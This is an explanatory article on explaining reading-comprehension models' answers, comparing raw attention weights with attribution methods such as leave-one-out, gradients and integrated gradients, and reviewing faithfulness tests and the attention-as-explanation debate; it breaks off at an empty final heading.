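# Explaining a reading-comprehension model's answers by attribution to passage words, compared with raw attention weights

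## How a reading model chooses an answer, and what it means to explain the choice

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering a question about a passage of text. Researchers in natural language processing use it to measure how well a program handles written language, usually by giving the program a passage, a question and a few answers to choose from. The programs that do well are neural networks with anywhere from a hundred million to many billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a network chose a given answer. One way to explain the choice is attribution, which gives each word of the passage a number for how much it supported the answer. Displaying the network's attention weights takes less computation, because the network already computes these numbers while processing the text. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights can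 also show how much each word supported the answer.

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), one of the best-known test sets, contains 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four possible answers, called candidates. The dataset marks one as correct (the ground-truth candidate), and the other three are distractors.

In one of their passages, set in an English village at a time when the receiver of a letter paid the postage, a mailman brings a letter for a girl called Alice. She studies the envelope and hands it back, saying "I don't have enough money to pay it". A gentleman pays for her. She then tells him that she never needed the letter, because her fiancé Tom had agreed to put signs on the envelope: a cross means that he is well, a circle that he has found work. Why did she hand the letter back? The candidates, slightly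 shortened, are:

- A: she did not know whose letter it was
- B: she could not afford the postage
- C: she did not want to open it
- D: she already knew what was in it

The right answer is D. But a whole sentence of the passage supports B, and only the later talk of signs shows that the sentence gives an excuse. Lai and colleagues cite this question as an example that requires reading the whole story.

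An explanation made of passage words assigns a number to every word in the story, usually shown as shading in a heatmap. If the model chose D, one would hope for high numbers on "cross", "circle" and "signs". If it chose B, they would presumably be on "enough money". If the model chose D but the high numbers are on "money", either it reached the right answer for a bad reason or the numbers are wrong, and we can't tell which from the heatmap alone. In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) class this kind of explanation as local because it concerns one input rather than the model's general behaviour. A rationale is a similar kind of explanation that offers a set of passage words as the reason for an answer, without numbering them by importance.

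### Three ways of answering

What exactly there is to explain depends on how the model produces its answer.

BERT, a network that Google published in 2018, is an encoder. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one vector per token, each computed with access to the text on both sides. For a dataset of four-way choices about everyday situations, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built four input sequences, one per candidate. The recipe carries over to exam questions, and *Fine- and Coarse-Granularity Hybrid Self-Attention for Efficient BERT* (2022) gives the layout for RACE: a special classification token, then the passage, the question and one candidate, with a separator token after each. The network's final vector at the classification token, $c_k$ for candidate $k$, goes through a learned layer that turns it into a single raw score, the logit $z_k$.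 A softmax then turns the four logits into probabilities:

$$z_k = w \cdot c_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If B had a logit of 2, D of 1 and the others of 0, the probabilities would be about 0.61 for B, 0.22 for D and 0.08 each for A and C, and the model would choose B. The four passes use the same parameters and are combined only in the softmax, so the text of D does not affect the logit of B. With this set-up *RoBERTa* (2019), a retrained and stronger BERT, reached 83.2% on RACE, compared with 43% for the best systems of 2017. It also truncated any passage that would take the input past 512 tokens, so the removed words had no influence on the answer that would need explaining.

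The second format has no list of candidates. The model marks a stretch of the passage, called a span, as its answer. This would not work for Alice's reasons, which the passage never states in one place, but it would for "What did the circle mean?". Devlin and colleagues add two learned vectors to BERT, $S$ for starts and $E$ for ends. With $T_i$ as the network's final vector for passage token $i$, the probability that the answer starts there is

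$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

and the same formula with $E$ gives the end. The score of the span from $i$ to $j$ is $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the model returns the best-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. Every span is in effect a candidate, and a passage of 300 tokens has 45,150 of them.

Large language models work differently again. They predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it, so passage and question go into one prompt, and the evaluator has to decide how to get an answer out. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, distinguish a cloze formulation from a multiple-choice one. In the cloze formulation the prompt stops after the question, and the model scores the full text of each candidate as a continuation:

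$$\ell_k = \sum_t \log P(a_k^t \mid x, a_k^{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $a_k^t$ is token $t$ of candidate $k$. Every extra token lowers the sum, so evaluators often divide it by the candidate's length. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists the candidates with letters, and the model scores only the letters. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argued for letters when cloze scoring was universal. Qian and colleagues find that cloze scoring still suits small models early in training, while letters become competitive as models grow.

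According to *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a model that answers with a letter must work out the answer and then map it to its letter, a step known as symbol binding. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found the two steps at different places inside two mid-sized models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the models' internal vectors which option the model would choose. A probe could already do this right after the last option. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, the vectors at that point still identified the chosen text but no longer the chosen letter. The letter became readable only in late layers, close to where the model outputs its answer. An explanation of why the letter "B" received a high logit therefore partly describes how the model maps an option to its letter, which is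 unrelated to Alice or her postage.

Chat models mostly write out their answers. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in over a hundred languages, lets them write up to 2,048 tokens. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out that looking only at the first token can then mislead, because the reply may open with "I believe the answer is" or with an "A" that merely starts a sentence. To explain a written answer, a researcher has to choose a number to represent it, such as the log-likelihood of the answer's text.

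### Attention weights

BERT and most large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Each position in the text carries a vector, and each layer updates that vector by mixing in information from other positions. The parts that do the mixing are attention heads. From the vector at position $i$ a head computes a query $q_i$. From the vector at every position $j$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. All three come from learned matrix multiplications. The attention weight from $i$ to $j$ is

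$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the head's output at $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. For all positions at once, the formula reads

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the dot products from growing so large that the softmax saturates and training stalls.

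For a given $i$, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they resemble shares of importance, and Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Each head in a transformer has its own set of weights. The smaller BERT has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), and the larger has 384. With an input of 400 tokens, each head produces 160,000 weights, and the smaller BERT produces about 23 million in all. A heatmap shows only one value per token, so whoever makes it has to pick a row (often the one for the classification token), pick a layer or pool several, and average over the heads or select among them. Vaswani and colleagues gave the model several heads because a single one would average away the differences between the things worth attending to. Raw attention, the usual heatmap of averaged weights, can lose those differences again because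 it averages over the heads.

The formula limits what attention weights can explain in two further ways. First, after the first layer, the vector at "money" already holds information from the surrounding words, so a large weight on that position can't be read as a large weight on the word itself. Second, a weight measures how much a position contributes to the mix, not how that contribution affects any answer. It cannot be negative, so it cannot mark a word as evidence against B. When the prompt letters the options, the position that produces the answer has one set of weights, so the heatmap is the same for A, B, C and D. Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that tests from 2019 on found no consistent correlation between attention weights and more direct measures of a word's importance, though other researchers disputed what this implies.

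### Attribution scores

An attribution score estimates how much a word in a given input raised or lowered a single number that the model computes from that input. Let $x$ be the whole input and $F$ the number, called the explanation target. The score of word $i$ is then a function $a(i, x, F)$. Explanations often leave the target unstated, even though changing it, for example from the logit of B to the logit of D, may change every score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines the scores as one real number per token for the model's prediction, so its definition includes a particular target.

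Most methods grow out of one of two ideas. Ablation removes or masks something and measures the change in the target. In leave-one-out ablation this happens one word at a time:

$$a_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ without word } i)$$

The other idea is to take the gradient of the target $F$ with respect to the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the network's input. The gradient measures how fast $F$ would change if that vector moved a little. For the smaller BERT, it has 768 numbers per token, which analysts reduce to one by taking the gradient's length as a vector or its dot product with the embedding.

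Leave-one-out ablation can give low scores to words that matter. If two sentences of the passage both support D, deleting a word from either may change nothing, because the other sentence still supports D. Gradients describe the effect of tiny shifts in a word's embedding, but the shifted embedding doesn't correspond to any actual word. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one. Sun also lists other families of methods, including surrogate methods such as LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results.

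### Faithful and plausible

All of these methods produce heatmaps, and the heatmaps can disagree, so choosing among them requires knowing what makes one good. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. If the model chose D because of some quirk in the wording of the candidates, a heatmap that highlights the cross and the circle would be plausible but not faithful.

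Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. They also show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. If a system highlighted random content words whenever the model was right and random punctuation whenever it was wrong, users would get better at spotting errors, even though the highlights would have no connection to what the model did with the text.

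Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could recognise the model's real reasons would not need the explanation. They also recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task, instead of classing it as faithful or unfaithful, because every explanation simplifies and a counterexample can always be found.

### The usual tests

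DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the words that support each answer, and defined two tests of faithfulness by removal. Let $\hat{y}$ be the answer the model chose, $p_{\hat{y}}$ its probability, and $r$ the top-scoring words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(r)$$

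Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability falls when the top words are deleted, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only the top words are kept, so a small fall is good. The model gave B a probability of 0.61. If deleting Alice's sentence about money lowered that to 0.25, comprehensiveness would be 0.36. If that sentence alone gave 0.58, sufficiency would be 0.03. The results depend on how many words count as "top", so DeYoung and colleagues measure both for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average the results.

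Agreement with human rationales tests plausibility. For a selected set of words, DeYoung and colleagues measure the overlap with the words people marked. For graded scores, they use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the marked words rank above the rest. The test is awkward for exam questions because a person marks the words that justify D, and if the model chose B, a faithful explanation ought to differ from those marks.

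The two kinds of test can rank methods in opposite orders. On MultiRC, the collection's reading-comprehension dataset with questions that draw on several sentences, attention agreed with people better than LIME did (0.244 against 0.208). But attention scored 0.036 on comprehensiveness, close to the 0.029 of random scores, while LIME scored 0.213. Some of LIME's lead on comprehensiveness may arise because both LIME and the test work by altering the input.

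Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict what the model does. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on people in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) and found clear improvements in their predictions in only two cases, one of which used tabular data, not text. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

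Such studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have replaced people with models. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein train a second model to imitate the first, with the highlighted words added to its input, and measure how much the words help. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model used as the simulator can bypass the explanation. If it can answer the question about Alice unaided, it will match a competent model most of the time, whatever the heatmap shows.

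### Passages with words missing

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and every ablation method run the model on text that nobody would write. Deleting "don't" from Alice's excuse creates a new claim, that she has enough money, instead of just removing information. Keeping only the top 5% of the passage leaves a handful of stray words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of removing a word: deleting it, replacing it with a mask token, setting its embedding to zero, blocking attention to it, or averaging the model's predictions over likely substitutes. All five can still produce unnatural inputs, though some lead to stranger ones than others.

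Replacing words with the mask token may not be a safe way to remove them, even for BERT, which learned language by guessing masked words. That training masked only about 12% of the tokens, and the later training on questions masked none, whereas a sufficiency test that keeps 5% of the words masks 95%.

When removing words changes a single trained model's prediction, Hase and colleagues hold that the removal clearly caused the change. They reject an older argument that one cannot tell whether the model's confidence fell because information was missing or because the input had become strange. Their own objection concerns how people interpret importance scores. Readers expect the scores to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike anything in its training, the model's output depends heavily on chance factors such as its random starting weights, which also affect the scores.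 In their simplest example, a BERT model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token. The model learned nothing about this input from its training data, yet every importance score depends on the model's output for it.

They propose training the model on ablated text too, by adding a copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. Models trained this way handled ablated text much better and lost 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six text-classification datasets. This remedy requires retraining the model, so it can't help someone explain an existing model they cannot change.

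## Attention weights tested on questions about news stories

By 2019, papers routinely showed attention heatmaps as explanations, assuming that the words with high weights were responsible for the model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if it held, attention weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the model's answer. They checked both predictions on text classification, inference between pairs of sentences, and four sets of reading questions.

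One of the four datasets is built from CNN news stories. Each question is a sentence about a story with one name taken out, and the answer is one of the people, places or organisations in the story. Codes replace all the names, so a model can't answer from general knowledge. In one story, police arrest four employees of a clothing chain after a minister notices a camera pointed at a changing room. The question is "federal education minister @placeholder visited a @entity15 store in @entity17, saw cameras", and the answer is @entity13. The stories average 761 tokens.

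The other three sets are bAbI tasks, which use artificial stories with a vocabulary of 40 words. The first task requires one fact from the story to answer each question, as in "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden. Where is Sandra?" The second and third tasks require chaining together two and three facts, respectively.

The main model is older in design than BERT. A recurrent network (a bidirectional LSTM) reads the passage word by word in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$, called a hidden state, at each position. A vector $Q$ represents the question. Attention compares the two, and the weighted sum of hidden states gives the answer:

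$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t\big(v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)\big), \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

The model gives each passage word a single attention weight, so drawing the heatmap doesn't require picking a layer or averaging over heads. In that respect, this set-up is a more favorable test of attention than BERT would be.

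### Agreement with gradients and ablation

For the first test, Jain and Wallace computed two other importance scores for every word. One is the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed and the sign dropped. The other is leave-one-out ablation, for which they measured the change in the answer probabilities by the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}, \hat{y}') = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k |\hat{y}_k - \hat{y}'_k|$$

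which counts any movement of probability between answers. The explanation target is therefore the whole set of probabilities, and a word that supported the chosen answer can get the same score as one that opposed it.

They then compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which takes every pair of words and checks whether two measures put them in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A value of 0.20 means that, ties aside, 60% of pairs come in the same order and 40% in the opposite order. These are the averages on the question sets:

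| Questions | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The agreement between attention weights and attributions is weak. It is statistically significant for 99% of the CNN stories, but with hundreds of words per story, even a weak relationship is significant. Most of the classification datasets gave somewhat higher values, between about 0.3 and 0.5.

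The last column comes from a much simpler model, in which each position's vector depends only on the word at that position. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the trouble, since its hidden state at one word may hold information from any other word. The formulas support this. With the weights fixed, the simple model's gradient for word $t$ is $\alpha_t$ times the effect of that word's own vector, so the attention weight is a factor in the score. In the recurrent model, the gradient for word $t$ adds up the word's influence through every hidden state, each with its own attention weight, and $\alpha_t$ is only one of those weights. The simple model was also markedly worse at answering the questions, so using it instead would give a more faithful heatmap but less accurate answers.

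A $\tau$ of 0.20 is hard to interpret for a story of 761 words, because most of the words have almost no influence and their ranking is mostly noise. Attention could agree perfectly with gradients on the ten most important words and still score close to zero. Jain and Wallace concede this, but they point out that gradients and leave-one-out are affected by the same noise and still agree with each other better than attention agrees with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average across the datasets.

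A second reason for caution is that the recurrent model answered 100% of bAbI's one-fact questions correctly, but only 48% of the two-fact and 62% of the three-fact questions. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) trained a similar model that got 95.8% of the two-fact and 92.8% of the three-fact questions right. The lowest correlations in the table may therefore be partly due to the model never having learned the task.

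### Shuffled and adversarial weights

The second test keeps the hidden states fixed and changes only the attention weights. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words of a passage 100 times, recomputed the output each time, and took the median change in output. In text classification, they often found that the model gave nearly the same output after shuffling when one word in the passage had a very large weight.

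The results for the news questions were different. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, a reply to Jain and Wallace, note that the original paper's plots show how hard it was to change the CNN answers by random shuffling. Vashishth and colleagues' model answered 63.4% of the CNN questions correctly, and shuffling the attention weights lowered its accuracy by 54.8 points. The drop was between 66 and 69 points on the bAbI tasks, compared with an average of about 4 in text classification. So when the alternative weights are random, attention in question answering passes Jain and Wallace's test.

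They also searched for alternatives deliberately. For each passage, an optimiser looked for weights $\alpha'$ as different as possible from the model's own that would leave the output almost unchanged. In simplified form:

$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)) \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets share no positions. $\epsilon$ was 0.05 for the questions and 0.01 for classification. It was larger for the questions because they have more possible answers, over which small changes add up. Jain and Wallace report that every dataset had many cases where one word had a high weight, yet a quite different set of weights gave effectively the same output.

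Their two worked examples from question answering are less dramatic than that sounds. In the changing-room story, the model's attention was on the name @entity13 where the minister visits the shop. The adversarial weights moved it to the same name further down, where she makes her accusation, and the output changed by 0.005. For "Where is Sandra?", the output changed by 0.003. The story contains the word "garden" twice, and according to Wiegreffe and Pinter, the adversarial weights in these examples only shift to another copy of the correct word. They find this unsurprising because the hidden state at a word usually reflects that word, so either copy can supply the answer. The divergence measure still scores a complete move from one "garden" to the other as highly as a move to "travelled".

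The choice of copy would still affect how someone interprets the heatmap. If it highlights "garden" in the sentence about John, a reader would naturally conclude that the model confused John with Sandra. The model's output gives no reason to prefer one heatmap over the other.

### What a heatmap of weights leaves out

Jain and Wallace's formula makes it easy to see how a large weight can go with a small influence. Before the softmax, the logit of answer $k$ is

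$$z_k = \theta_k \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t \, (\theta_k \cdot h_t)$$

Each position contributes its attention weight times an effect, $\theta_k \cdot h_t$, which can vary in size and sign, but the heatmap shows only the weight.

In this toy example with invented numbers, a model of this kind reads only three words of the story about Alice's letter. The explanation target is the logit of answer D, that she already knew what was in the letter.

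| Word | Attention weight | Effect on D's logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| envelope | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| signs | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| money | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

"Envelope" gets twice as much attention as "signs" but contributes a tenth as much. "Money" counts against D, but in a heatmap of attention weights it would look like mild support.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, in effect compared these columns, though only on text classification. They removed items from the top of a ranking until the model changed its decision, so a better ranking should need fewer removals. They ranked items by attention weight and by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, roughly the effect column. In every model with an encoder that mixes context, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.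 Ranking by the product of weight and gradient, roughly the contribution column, often did slightly better than the gradient alone. Removing only the most attended item left the decision unchanged more than four times out of five.

BERT's attention weights are harder still to interpret because much of the attention goes to tokens that carry no content. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator tokens, compared with about a sixty-fourth if it were spread evenly. The gradients showed that changing these weights has little effect on the output, so they suggest that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply.

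Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* why a token with a large attention weight can contribute little to a head's output. The head transforms the vector at each position before adding it to the weighted sum. Each position therefore contributes $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, whose size depends on the length of the transformed vector $f(x_j)$ as well as on the weight. For separators, larger weights tend to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69). Common words also tend to have short vectors. Word frequency was strongly related to vector length but hardly at all to attention weight, so BERT reduces the contribution of words like "the" in a way that the weights don't show.

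This is a problem for explaining BERT's multiple-choice answers with the classification token's row of weights. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that in the last layer of BERT models trained for particular tasks, the classification token attends most to the separator on most of the tasks. Using the length of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ instead of the weight would correct for this. But the length would still not distinguish "signs" from "money", because two vectors of equal length can have opposite effects on D's logit.

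Even if attention weights correctly measured each position's contribution, that contribution would come from a hidden state, which is only loosely tied to the word at that position. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, argue that text classification doesn't require a recurrent network to preserve each word's identity, and that the network probably discards whatever the task doesn't need. They tie hidden states more closely to words, for example by penalising the distance between them or by also training the network to predict masked words. They report that this makes attention a more faithful explanation, again only in classification. Serrano and Smith's results are consistent with this. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that uses only a few neighbouring words, far fewer removals were needed to change a decision, and with no encoder at all, attention did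 about as well as gradients.

### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter object mainly to how the adversarial weights are produced. A model's attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the model. An optimiser finds the adversarial weights separately for each passage and substitutes them for the model's own. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the model would never have produced these weights, so they can hardly count as an equally good account of what it did. To show that attention is arbitrary, one would need an actual model that makes the same predictions but consistently attends to different words across a whole dataset. They add that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

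Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore tried to train such adversarial models. They worked only with two-way text classification, on film reviews, news topics and medical records, and left question answering to future work. On film reviews, for example, one adversarial model matched the original, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906, while its weights diverged from the original's by 0.405 on average. But training a whole model to diverge was harder than searching passage by passage, and they conclude that the earlier search made attention seem considerably easier to manipulate than it is.

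They also gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights pick out important words, this network should do better with them. On the diabetes records, it reached an F1 of 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.503 with the adversary's and 0.404 with equal weights. On film reviews, it scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.863 with equal ones. But on the anaemia records, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original model's.

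That is decent evidence that trained attention finds words that matter for the task. It is less clear that the model relied on those words, because a second network can benefit from a hint that the first one didn't use. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, which they think need testing on people, but they don't claim to have shown that its explanations are faithful. They accept the correlation results and say that the adversaries should worry anyone looking for the one true account of a prediction.

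Vashishth and colleagues give the better defence of attention weights for reading questions. In text classification there is no question, so a word's attention score depends only on its own hidden state and a fixed learned vector. Attention then works like a gate that lets some kinds of word through more than others, and the model can manage without it. In reading comprehension, the score also depends on the question $Q$. The weights should change if the question is about John instead of Sandra, and the rest of the model has to rely on what they select. Training could not make up for the missing attention in this case. A model that Vashishth and colleagues trained with all weights equal from the start lost 30.8 points on CNN, compared with about half a point on average in classification.

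They also had people judge whether the three most attended words were relevant to the prediction. On bAbI the answer was yes in 98.5% of cases. After shuffling, the model was right only 24% of the time. On film reviews it was still right 84% of the time with shuffled weights. (A one-line bAbI story is an easy case for such grading compared with an exam passage.)

Jain and Wallace's title is therefore too strong for question answering, where attention does select what the model uses. The shuffling results don't settle whether the weights also rank words by importance. In the toy example, swapping the weights so that "money" gets 0.6, "envelope" 0.3 and "signs" 0.1 drops D's logit from 0.56 to −0.37. The model is very sensitive to its weights, yet its most attended word contributes almost nothing. The same model can give a high weight to the position with the answer, and fail without it, while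 its ranking of the remaining words is close to meaningless.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why one would use attention to explain predictions. Gradients and ablation directly measure which input words mattered for a prediction, covering the whole path from the words to the chosen output, while an attention weight describes one point on that path. Researchers even check attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could use the gradients themselves. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network, which weakens the usual argument that attention is more convenient.

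This argument holds even if Vashishth and colleagues are right about everything. The alternatives are still imperfect, and Bastings and Filippova say that nobody can fully understand a deep network's prediction from scores on its input words. They also think attention's role inside a network is well worth studying for its own sake.

### Moving the attention of language models

Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, July 2026) examined the question in four language models that are small by current standards, with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters.

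They started from the hypothesis that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks pass context along a sentence. If this happens through attention, more attention to these tokens should help the model use its context. To test this, they added a constant to the attention score of every such token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. This raised attention to these tokens by 16 to 24% at a distance of five tokens.

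The extra attention mostly didn't improve performance. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B gained 1.6 percentage points on average over distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points over 40 to 90, which Dangal and Shakya count as a net effect of about zero. The larger LLaMA got worse by up to 5 points, though this result comes from only two runs. Inserting actual commas at clause boundaries often did help. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what the model computes at their positions rather than how much attention they receive. In the toy example, raising the weight on "envelope" likewise changes little because its effect is 0.1.

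The experiment changed the attention weights by a fairly small amount, though. In OPT-1.3B the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and Dangal and Shakya did not check whether it had changed at the longer distances. The effect of more attention to commas and prepositions is also weak evidence about what more attention to "signs" would do.

A second part of the study supports its conclusion less well than Dangal and Shakya believe. They gave the models four facts about people with made-up names and checked whether the right name outranked the other three. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84% of the time and the smaller LLaMA 58.5%. LLaMA's attention also fades faster with distance, by 90% at 80 tokens against 82% for OPT, so its lower score is what one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya say the opposite. Their conclusion is better supported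 by the fact that both models scored higher at longer distances, where attention is weaker, although longer distances in this design also spread the facts further apart.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares attention, without intervening, when a model obeys an instruction not to use a certain word and when it fails to. In the cases where the pull towards the word was strongest, the word's mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.012 at the moment of decision when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. "Do not" received 0.006 either way. A heatmap of these averages would look almost the same whether or not the model was about to obey. Both 2026 studies average over all heads, which could hide a few heads whose attention does track the outcome.

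## Integrated gradients on questions answered by a span of text

Gradients, which Bastings and Filippova prefer to attention weights, can miss words that plainly matter. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show why with a tiny network that has two inputs and, in effect, the output

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$$

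Suppose a passage states the answer twice. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first statement is present and 0 if it is missing, let $x_2$ do the same for the second, and let $f$ be the answer's score, which is 1 if at least one statement is present and 0 otherwise. At $(1,1)$ the function is flat, so both gradients are zero. Leave-one-out ablation also gives zero for each statement, because $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$. Both methods therefore assign no importance to either statement, even though removing both would drop the score to 0.

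### An average along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. It averages the gradient of the target $F$ along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

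$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the baseline is $(0,0)$, a passage with neither statement. The path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where $f$ equals $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5, and each statement gets a score of 0.5.

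The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly how much $f$ rose between the baseline and the input. This holds for any input and practically any network, and it is known as completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

For text, each $x_i$ is one coordinate of a word's embedding. Adding up the attributions of a word's coordinates gives the word one signed score, and the words' scores still add up to the change in the target.

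In practice one replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

With five points, the gradient in the example is 1 at the points 0.2 and 0.4, and 0 at the other three, so each statement scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking completeness this way and adding points until the total is about right. They usually needed between 20 and 300 points, though they needed up to 1,000 for a translation system.

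Integrated gradients also splits the credit evenly when the question requires combining two facts. Suppose $f = x_1 x_2$. The gradient along the path is now $\alpha$, which also averages 0.5, so each fact scores 0.5. The scores are therefore the same for a passage that gives the answer twice and one where the reader needs both facts. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, giving 0 to each repeated statement and 1 to each required fact. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

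Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justify integrated gradients by its mathematical properties instead of by experiments, because no test they could think of separated a bad explanation from a misbehaving model or a strange test input. One property is that two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. Another is that, among methods that average gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such results fix the kind of method and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions.

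The properties also don't determine the baseline. With $(0.5, 0.5)$ as the baseline in the example, $f$ is 1 along the whole path, so both statements score zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives a similar case, in which the whole path lies in a flat region. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline for images and vectors of zeros for text, though the zero vectors don't correspond to any word. They argue that zeros work because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero the natural limit as words become less important.

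### Breaking models with their own attributions

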